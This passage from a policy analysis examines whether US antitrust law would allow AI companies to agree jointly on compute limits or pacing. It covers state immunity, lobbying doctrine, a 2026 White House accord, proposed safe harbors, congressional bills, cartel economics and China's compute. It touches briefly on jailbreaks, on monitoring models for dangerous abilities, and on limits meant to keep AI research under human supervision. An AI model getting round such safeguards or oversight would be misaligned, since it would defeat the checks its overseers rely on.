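A state could meet both conditions with a law that capped compute and an independent agency that set each company's share, much as Texas did with oil. The companies could propose the numbers as long as the agency really decided them. The five state legislators who called for a jointly negotiated pacing framework have not created such a law or agency, so labs that acted on their statement would have no state policy or supervision to rely on.

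A state program would also have limited reach. California grew nearly all of the country's raisins, but the largest AI data centers are spread across several states. If California restricted only the sites within its borders, companies could build elsewhere. If it tried to limit how much compute a San Francisco lab rented in Indiana, opponents would probably challenge the law as unconstitutional. The immunity protects against federal antitrust claims, so it would not necessarily stop a suit under another state's law.

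### Asking for a law, and obeying one

Companies that can't legally agree on a limit may still ask the government to impose one. In the 1950s, eastern railroads paid for a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against their competitors in trucking, and disguised some of it as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors to seek a law together, even one meant to harm their rivals. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this rule, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to lobbying executive officials.

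AI companies could therefore hire a joint lobbyist, draft a bill that capped everyone's compute and campaign for it together. If Congress passed the bill, customers could not recover damages from the companies for having asked for it. The companies would still have to compete until the law took effect. They might want to compare their construction plans to propose a sensible cap, but the right to lobby would not automatically protect that exchange. Each company could instead give its figures separately to congressional staff.

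The protection covers petitions to a government but not to a private organization. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against a rule allowing plastic conduit. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune. AI companies would face the same problem if they voted for a compute limit in their own standards body and hoped that governments would adopt it later.

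A binding law would remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Companies would also need an express antitrust exemption if the law told them to negotiate the limits among themselves, but not if it gave each company a fixed limit, since they would then have nothing to agree on.

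No existing federal law clearly lets an agency cap how much compute companies own. The Defense Production Act has given presidents the power to allocate scarce materials for national defense, and it shields companies from damages for obeying such an order. But that power was due to end in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Using it to keep chips out of data centers would also stretch its purpose, which is to get materials to the military or civilians who need them.

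### Why an official's encouragement is not enough

Government employees can't make an agreement legal by tolerating it, as the oil companies of the 1930s learned. The same issue came up when the State Department, which wanted to avoid formal import quotas, persuaded Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States starting in 1969. The companies wrote letters stating how much they would ship. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued, and in 1973 a federal judge in Washington declared that the President had no power to exempt the arrangement from antitrust law.

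An appeals court set that declaration aside the next year because Consumers Union had already dropped its antitrust claim. The declaration therefore isn't binding precedent, but Congress took the risk seriously enough to pass a law protecting the steelmakers retroactively. AI companies would be unwise to count on a similar law, particularly if the officials who had encouraged them had left office.

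The rule exists because officials control only their own agency's decisions, so customers and states can still sue. Official encouragement may still help in a criminal case, because prosecutors would have trouble showing that executives meant to break the law if a responsible official had told them the plan was legal. It would offer little protection against claims for triple damages.

### The White House Accord

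On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection: monitoring their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent auditor that checks them again, and a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

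The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." The signatories accepted that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions anything in the accord that limits compute or the pace of progress, or that gives protection from competition law. Microsoft and Amazon, which own a large share of the world's AI compute, were not among its six signatories. The accord would therefore be a weak basis for a capacity limit even if it had legal force.

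Most of what the companies promised needs no antitrust protection, because each can hire an auditor or set up a board committee without restricting what anyone sells. The regular meetings are riskier. The companies could probably defend a discussion of how to test models, but if executives compared construction plans or release dates, the President's invitation would not protect them. In a later lawsuit, a plaintiff could also cite the meetings as evidence that the companies had an opportunity to make a deal.

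The administration could give the meetings antitrust protection by following the procedure in section 708. No public sign exists that it has made the required findings or that the Attorney General has approved anything under that law. Protecting the talks on safety standards might be a fairly small step, since the President already supports them, but extending the protection to a limit on compute would be a much larger one.

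### The 2026 inquiry into collaboration

For more than two decades, the Justice Department and the FTC had public guidelines on how they judged collaborations among competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department announced a joint inquiry with the FTC into new guidance. The agencies asked about subjects such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing. They didn't ask specifically about AI safety, but several organizations raised it.

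The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked for a safe harbor covering AI safety and cybersecurity. It noted that Anthropic had requested guidance on safety coordination as early as 2023. It also cited a warning that Project Glasswing might violate Section 1. In that project, Anthropic gave other technology companies early access to a powerful model so they could fix security flaws. A 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information is still in force, but the institute argued that it doesn't adequately cover newer problems such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get around a model's safeguards).

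Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, made a more detailed proposal in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026). He argues that the agencies should ordinarily leave alone joint safety testing, technical standards, and collaborations that expand AI infrastructure, such as buying electricity for data centers together. The safe harbors would exclude naked agreements on output, so they would not protect companies that agree to build less. The Competitive Enterprise Institute endorsed that exclusion.

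Other submissions would not help a capacity limit either. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sought protection for safety standards and information sharing. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, wanted the agencies to restore the old safety zone for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to set a 25% threshold for joint research. The five leading labs' combined share would probably exceed both thresholds if the market were defined as frontier models. The old safety zones also never covered agreements that were illegal per se.

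State attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide. A group of them opposed automatic safe harbors for information sharing and preferred case-by-case review, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published new ones by early December. Felstead would like the agencies to explain in the new guidelines when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason. That would help labs design a defensible pause, but guidelines don't bind courts, and a judge hearing a customer's lawsuit could still apply the per se rule.

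## What would a new safe harbor look like, and who wants one?

AI companies would probably need a new law from Congress to limit capacity together, but hardly anyone is publicly asking for one. An antitrust exemption takes some conduct out of competition law, while a safe harbor protects companies only as long as they meet certain conditions. In September 2026 Amodei asked for protection for conversations about safety, which would not cover a promise to build less. In November he called for legislation that would bind every frontier lab. Officials and antitrust experts have mostly been suspicious of an exemption. A draft House bill might let the government limit compute directly, which would make an agreement between companies unnecessary.

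### Talking, promising and obeying

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that opponents therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. The antitrust debate is similarly confused because people often treat three different proposals as one.

| Proposal | What companies could do | Who would choose the limit | Would it permit a capacity agreement? |
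|---|---|---|---|
| Protect safety conversations | Discuss dangers, incidents and tests | Nobody | No |
| Protect an agreement to slow down | Promise one another to hold back | The companies, unless the law says otherwise | Yes, if it covers compute |
| Impose a limit by law | Obey it | Congress or an agency | It would make one unnecessary |

A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 appears to protect only information sharing. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, it would create a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share information about threats. If Anthropic discovered that criminals had used its model to attack a power company, it could warn OpenAI without fearing a lawsuit. Such an exemption would not cover an agreement between the two companies on how many chips to buy.

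A safe harbor for conversations could still reduce capacity if Congress wrote it loosely. Plaintiffs often rely on evidence of contact between companies to show that they agreed to act alike. Suppose a new law let executives discuss how fast it was safe to build, and kept those discussions out of court. Each company could then cut its construction plans by a third, and customers would struggle to prove that the companies had agreed to the cuts rather than each acting out of caution. A careful law would protect discussions of how models fail and how to test them, but not discussions of construction plans or release dates.

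### From a waiver to a law

In his September essay, Amodei asked mainly for protection for conversations between labs. He wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least ..." Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. But Amodei also wants labs to agree on limits to the rate of progress. A waiver that covered only conversations would let labs discuss such a limit but leave them exposed to antitrust liability once they adopted it.

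Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is easier to defend for some kinds of work than others. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Each lab can do that alone, so it raises no antitrust problem. Labs can probably compare safety tests under existing law too, as Miller argues. But Altman's position doesn't help companies that want to agree with each other to build less.

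By October, some AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that went further than Amodei's narrow waiver because it would protect an agreement to slow down. Law360 reported that the Trump administration called this broader request "moat-digging."

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), emphasizes legislation and outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing, which includes government power to block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely.

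Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's own wait is thus only about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. This is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts, though Anthropic may also want to try a short wait before a longer one.

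The essay also rejects two favors that companies often seek in return for regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's statements that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. An antitrust safe harbor could similarly protect companies from lawsuits by customers who had paid higher prices, but not from lawsuits by the victims of a dangerous model.

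Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason to doubt how much regulation it will accept. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The November essay proposes more than the draft did, perhaps partly because of the criticism.

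### Why so many people oppose an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, objects to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. "All of my alarm bells go off," he said on September 15. He said new regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," and that adding an antitrust exemption should make everyone deeply suspicious (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson did not name Anthropic. He said he was giving a personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy.

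Ferguson's reasoning is economically sound. In the example with four firms, a joint limit raises each firm's profit from 256 to 400. But a newcomer free to build would then add 20 units, lowering the price from 60 to 40 and each signatory's profit to 200. An exemption would let the four firms stop competing with one another, and regulation could keep the newcomer out. Having both is worth more to the firms than having either alone.

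David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, more bluntly accused AI companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel," in a post quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Sacks also opposes an AI regulator. Fortune (2026) reports that he calls the idea "a DMV for AI," after the American offices that issue driver's licenses, and told Amodei that it would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. That is plausible for labs that depend on copying, but much less so for research that Chinese labs do themselves.

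Other critics want more government involvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his company's commercial ambitions, since Anthropic did not delay going public. Karpf mainly objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI labs to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks to use until better leadership arrives in Washington.

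Sacks and Karpf agree on little except that the companies should not receive an exemption to agree privately on capacity limits. Sacks would leave the companies to compete, while Karpf would have the government restrain them.

The antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in November were less hostile to the companies but nearly as opposed to an exemption. The Chamber had asked whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most of the experts said no, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One cited a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Another worried that technology would soon outpace any rules Congress wrote, and said agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one was open to an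 exemption and thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

One expert rejected an exemption because developers had already shown that they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. This expert argued that it would be better to regulate models in advance. That answer resembles Karpf's, and it suggests that some opponents of an exemption might accept a public limit on AI.

The panel was anonymous and chosen by the Chamber, so the replies are not a survey of the profession. The question was also about releasing new capabilities. Companies that wanted to build fewer data centers would probably have found even less support, because their agreement would affect far more customers. Guidance would not protect them from lawsuits by customers or states.

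Felstead is the most sympathetic of the legal commentators, but he too opposes "a general dispensation from antitrust law." He supports new guidance and, ideally, a statute. He also sees a case for a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with "conditions that prevent it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion." His proposals concern pauses in developing dangerous models, and he does not ask the law to protect limits on compute.

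### Would a slowdown help the leaders or the labs behind them?

Most of these critics suspect that the leading labs would use safety to keep out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the labs to drug companies that design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. The Patriot Post column, by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can afford and a startup can't. (Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it.) If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, and a lab with $100 million would spend 20%.

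Congress could reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, applied its audits to large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. But a startup that wanted to compete with the leaders would eventually lose the exemption, and the extra cost might deter investors well before then.

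Supporters of pacing can reply that it mostly slows the leading labs, because only labs with the most capable models would have to wait 60 days before using them for research. Erickson puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. Two 60-day waits would equal that lead. Meta would gain less than that, because the leaders would keep working on other things while they waited.

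This reply depends on how the law defines the models it covers. If a lab had to wait only when it moved ahead of everyone else, the others could catch up. But if every lab had to wait 60 days after reaching the same level of ability, a lab that was four months behind would still be four months behind afterward. That rule would preserve the leaders' position without necessarily strengthening it. A safety regulator might well prefer it, since a dangerous model is no safer when another lab has already built one like it.

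A capacity quota based on what companies already have would favor the leaders much more. Suppose the five largest labs agreed to add 3 million H100-equivalents to the roughly 6.1 million they were using at the end of 2025, and a new lab wanted to join. The table compares two ways to divide the growth, using Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | End of 2025 | After growth in proportion to existing compute | After equal growth for all six |
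|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| New lab | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Under proportional growth, OpenAI's lead over SpaceXAI widens from 1.1 million to 1.6 million, and the new lab gets nothing. It could enter only by buying part of another lab's quota, which its rivals could refuse to sell. No lab catches up, so the argument that a slowdown helps the labs that are behind fails. Under equal growth, SpaceXAI goes from about a third of OpenAI's compute to half, and the new lab has a chance to compete.

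Quotas based on ownership would go mostly to the hyperscalers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use. Google would then control both its own lab's growth and some of the capacity its competitors need.

The companies might still choose one of these methods because the agreement would achieve little without the largest owners of compute, which could refuse to sign anything that reduced their share. A common ceiling would be fairer to smaller labs. If no lab could use more than 1.7 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have to stop growing while the others caught up. But each new lab that joined could add another 1.7 million to the total, which would gradually defeat the purpose of the limit.

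### Conditions for a safe harbor

Congress would first have to define the danger that justified the agreement. "Safety" is too broad, because companies could use it to defend almost any restriction. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates," and a capacity limit needs the same three things. The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill show how a law might define a danger numerically, but they are easier to apply to a particular model than to a stock of chips, most of which will never be used for anything dangerous. In a law on capacity, Congress would have to explain how more compute would increase a specific danger, such as AI research that runs without human supervision.

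The companies should also have to use the least restrictive measure that works. A regulator could require them to start by halting models that had failed a safety test. If companies evaded the halt, the group could limit large training runs, and it could limit total compute only if that failed too. This order would delay the harm a capacity limit does to customers for as long as possible. But each step takes time, and a company that had already built the data centers could do a lot of damage before the group reached the last step.

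A public body would have to set the total capacity allowed, since the most profitable limit for the companies is rarely the safest or the best for society. It should also divide that total among the companies, or at least be able to reject the split they propose. Each company could submit its construction plans to that body separately, so that its rivals never saw them.

If a public body set both the total capacity and each company's share, the companies would have little left to agree on among themselves. Their main choice would be whether to join. That might make a safe harbor easier to pass than a mandatory limit, because Congress would not have to give an agency new powers over unwilling companies. But companies that refused to join could keep building, so Congress would have to decide whether a voluntary limit was worth much.

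The monitors would need to be independent of the companies they inspected. Karpf asks who would pay evaluators with desks at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. They would depend on Anthropic if it paid them similar salaries, and many would eventually apply to work there if they earned a fifth as much. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud. A safe harbor could reduce the risk by having a public agency choose the monitors and pay them from a fee on every member. It could also bar monitors from working for a member for a few years after they left. Counting chips takes less specialized skill than judging a model, so monitors for a capacity limit might be easier to find.

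The safe harbor should let any company that accepts the limit join on the same terms, and it should bar members from punishing companies that stay out, for instance by refusing to rent them chips. The public body could reserve part of the permitted growth for newcomers, so that they could enter without loosening the limit. A tenth of the 3 million H100-equivalents in the example would be 300,000, about the size of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. That would be enough to start a serious lab, though not to match the leaders.

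Companies that join the agreement should not be allowed to discuss prices, customers or costs with each other. This would prevent the most obvious abuse, but it would protect customers less than it seems to, because a limit on capacity raises prices even if nobody discusses them. Congress could charge a fee for each unit of permitted capacity and use the money to help customers. The fee would also make the agreement less attractive to companies that care mainly about profit.

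The public body should publish the members' names, the terms, the evidence for the danger and the reasons for the chosen limit. It might have to withhold details that would help an attacker, such as how to make a model do something harmful. Those exceptions should be narrow, since companies will tend to describe embarrassing information as dangerous.

Finally, the protection should expire fairly soon. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act can last five years, but the world's stock of compute has recently doubled about every nine months. A limit that made sense when companies signed it could be badly out of date within a year. A six-month term would suit the market better, and the public body could renew it only after finding that the original danger remained. Companies would find it hard to plan data centers around such a short term, but they already have trouble predicting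 demand.

A safe harbor with these conditions would also have to protect companies from state antitrust claims, because customers could otherwise sue under state law. It could not protect companies abroad, and Constantin notes that nobody had asked the EU for a similar clearance when Amodei made his request.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

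| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval first | Models must meet federal standards, and the government can block them |
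| Direct limits on pace | No | No | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

Hashim and colleagues mention no antitrust exemption in any of the three bills. The bills would put duties on individual companies, which could meet those duties without making promises to one another.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to authorizing a limit on compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

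The power could probably cover compute, since compute is the most obvious input to developing a model. But the wording seems to cover only the compute that companies use for development, not all they own. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so CAISI might be able to restrict the research half and leave the rest alone. That would be better for customers than a limit on total capacity, but harder to enforce. A company can switch the same chips from serving users to training a model, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing.

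The draft is also not entirely clear about who would set each company's limit. If CAISI set it, rivals would have no reason to discuss it. But if each company proposed its own limit and CAISI only approved it, companies might want to compare proposals beforehand. The law would not require them to compare, so they could still face an antitrust suit if they did. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that each company must prepare its proposal alone.

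*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get that authority almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would more than quadruple by then. A limit on inputs would therefore start from a much higher level than companies have today, unless the sponsors set an earlier date.

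Amodei's proposed speed limit and this part of the SAFE AI Act both aim to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise it. His version is simpler to check, because an inspector needs to know only when a lab finished a model and when the lab began using it for research. CAISI's power would be broader and more flexible, but the office would have to work out what to measure before it could set a limit.

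The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, and so far only one Republican backs it. Trahan wrote the original FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally backed her revised version. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should bring the bills more attention, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

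## If it were lawful, would the agreement hold?

Even if the law let companies limit capacity together, each would still earn more by building extra while its rivals held back. A lawful agreement among a few large companies could probably cope with this cheating, because large data centers are hard to hide and a government could fine offenders. The bigger dangers are companies that never signed, which could serve the customers that members turned away, and arguments among members over how much capacity each may have.

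### When cheating pays

In the example with four firms, each agrees to build 10 units and earns 400. If three keep to this and the fourth builds q units, the price is 70 − q and the fourth firm's profit is q × (50 − q). That profit is highest at 25 units, where the price falls from 60 to 45 and the fourth firm earns 625. The other three earn 250 each, slightly less than the 256 they would get from open competition, so they have no reason to continue with the agreement.

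Suppose they discover the cheating after one period and everyone competes from then on. The cheat has gained 225 (625 − 400) but loses 144 (400 − 256) in every later period. Let d be the value it puts today on one dollar of profit next period. A dollar two periods away is then worth d², and so on, so the later losses add up to 144 × d ÷ (1 − d). Keeping to the agreement pays if

144 × d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 225,

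which means that d must be at least 225 ÷ 369, or about 0.61.

A period is the time that rivals need to notice cheating and respond. If that takes one year, only a firm that demanded a return of more than 64% a year would cheat. The threshold falls to 28% a year if it takes two years, and to 13% if it takes four. Investors often expect that much from a risky business. More members also make the agreement harder to keep. The same calculation gives a minimum d of 0.53 for two firms and 0.75 for ten.

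The calculation assumes that the firms are identical, that demand stays the same, and that nobody knows when the agreement will end. If everyone knew the final period, each firm would cheat in it, because it would have no later profits to protect. That would leave the firms no reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the first. A limit that the government might renew avoids this, but only if renewal is likely enough. A firm that values a dollar of next period's profit at 95 cents today would keep to the limit only if it put the chance of renewal at 64% or more. Short terms protect customers from an outdated limit, but they give the firms less reason to comply.

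Unlike an illegal cartel, companies with a lawful agreement can ask a court to collect fines, so they don't have to rely on patience alone. If inspectors caught every cheat, a fine of more than 225 would remove the gain from cheating in the example. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed 450.

### Data centers outlast the agreement

The calculation also assumes that the cheat goes back to 16 units when the agreement collapses. In practice, a company that has built a data center will keep using it. If the cheat keeps its 25 units, the other three do best by building 13.75 each, and the cheat earns 344 per period instead of 256. That is only 56 less per period than it would earn under the agreement, so d must be at least 0.8 for the agreement to hold.

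A technical lead might last even longer. Felstead cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If one lab stayed on that trend for a year while its rivals made no progress, its models could complete tasks eight times as long as theirs. If the lead let the lab earn 400 or more per period permanently, it would break the agreement however patient it was. So the companies most likely to cheat are those that think a short lead in AI would be decisive.

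Slow construction makes cheating less attractive, however, because rivals may see a large site long before it opens. If they start building at once, everyone's new capacity arrives at about the same time, and the cheat's earnings fall from 400 to 256 without ever reaching 625. The greater risk is capacity that a company can add quickly and quietly, by renting chips or putting faster ones in an existing building.

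Sincere concern about safety would help less than one might expect, because concern strong enough to remove the temptation to cheat would also make this limit unnecessary. If a lab counted each extra unit as a harm worth 30 to itself, it would build no more than 10 units even if it could cheat, but four such labs would each build 10 without any agreement. Weaker concern would leave some temptation to cheat.

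### Companies that never sign

If the example has a fifth firm and all five compete, each builds 13.3 units, the total is 66.7 and the price is 33. If four of them hold to 10 units each, the fifth builds 20, so the total is 60 and the price is 40, as with the newcomer in the earlier example. The four signatories together build 13.3 fewer units than under competition and the outsider builds 6.7 more, which undoes half of their cut. By the same calculation, two outsiders would undo two-thirds.

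The outsider's profit rises from 178 to 400, while each signatory's rises only from 178 to 200. Each firm would therefore prefer to stay out while the other four sign. To deal with this, the firms could agree that the limit takes effect only when all the important firms have signed, but then any one of them could block it.

Fewer units don't necessarily mean less danger. Suppose that each of the outsider's units is twice as dangerous as a signatory's, because the outsider is less careful. The 6.7 units that the outsider adds then create as much danger as the signatories remove by giving up 13.3, and customers pay more for no gain in safety. Felstead quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that the world could become more dangerous if a slowdown helps "the least cautious actors" to close the gap.

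Even the estimate that an outsider undoes half of the cut may be too optimistic for AI. It assumes that firms can buy as many chips as they want at a fixed cost, so the outsider stops expanding because the price of compute falls. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Other buyers would probably take the chips that the signatories declined, and total capacity might barely change. If the five largest owners of compute signed an agreement, possible buyers would still hold 29% of the world's compute, based on figures for the end of 2025.

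The limit would reduce the total only if chipmakers produced less. They might if their largest customers canceled enough orders, but a government could restrict production or sales more reliably.

### How much could China add?

Chinese developers have good reason to expand if American companies hold back, but they don't have enough chips to replace much of what the Americans would give up. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the working chips at one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, equal 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

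By a rough calculation, a site like Horinger would replace little of the computing power that an agreement kept off the market. More than 60 very large sites worldwide, some still under construction, represent computing power equal to about 12 million H100s, or 27% of deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). That implies a world total of about 44 million. If signatories withheld a tenth of that, China would need about 54 more sites like Horinger to replace it. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Even if each chip matched an H100, they would replace less than 4% of the withheld compute.

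China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its AI compute, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported by the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia in October 2026. China would have to double its compute to make up for a 10% cut elsewhere. Its chip industry can't quickly supply that much, partly because it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

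The U.S. government could change this by allowing more exports. If it let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so three million of them would be nearly 7% of the world total. If American companies limited their capacity and Nvidia sold the spare chips to China, the agreement would mostly move computing power from the United States to China.

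Comparing totals also makes China look less capable than it is, because one lab can train a strong model with a small share of the world's compute. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their combined peak, the site would take about six months to perform the 5×10²⁶ operations that went into xAI's Grok 4. That model dates from 2025, and the calculation assumes the whole site works on one training run. But a long freeze in the United States would give Chinese labs time to match today's models without matching total American capacity.

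Other governments might also want to be outsiders. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A government that accepted this argument would probably offer land and electricity to any company willing to keep building.

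### Why real cartels collapsed

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews dozens of studies of legal and illegal cartels. Average duration in the larger samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed in less than a year, while others lasted decades. The paper also examines detailed histories of 19 industries, including bromine, cement, sugar and steel, with 50 separate periods of cooperation. The table shows what ended those periods.

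| Cause of collapse | Share of the 50 periods |
|---|---|
| New competitors | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on terms or shares | About a quarter |
| War | About 15% |
| Legal action | A little over 10% |
| Secret cheating | Less than 10% |

The remaining cases had no recorded cause or had not ended. The line between cheating and disagreement isn't always clear. In several of the larger samples, the two are counted together and account for between 24% and 59% of collapses. The samples are also not random, because they contain cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records. Still, the histories suggest that economists have worried too much about cheating and too little about newcomers.

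Successful cartels usually prevented cheating by collecting information, rather than by starting a price war after each offense. In the 1990s, makers of citric acid shared monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a company that had fallen short. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that international cartels with a plan for changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since the cartels that used it were probably already in trouble.

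Levenstein and Suslow's 2011 study also bears on the minimum value of d. They found that market interest rates had little effect on how long cartels lasted, but that a member's financial weakness was an important cause of collapse. A company short of money may need extra profit now, even if cheating costs it more later. AI labs that depend on investors could be in that position if funding became scarce.

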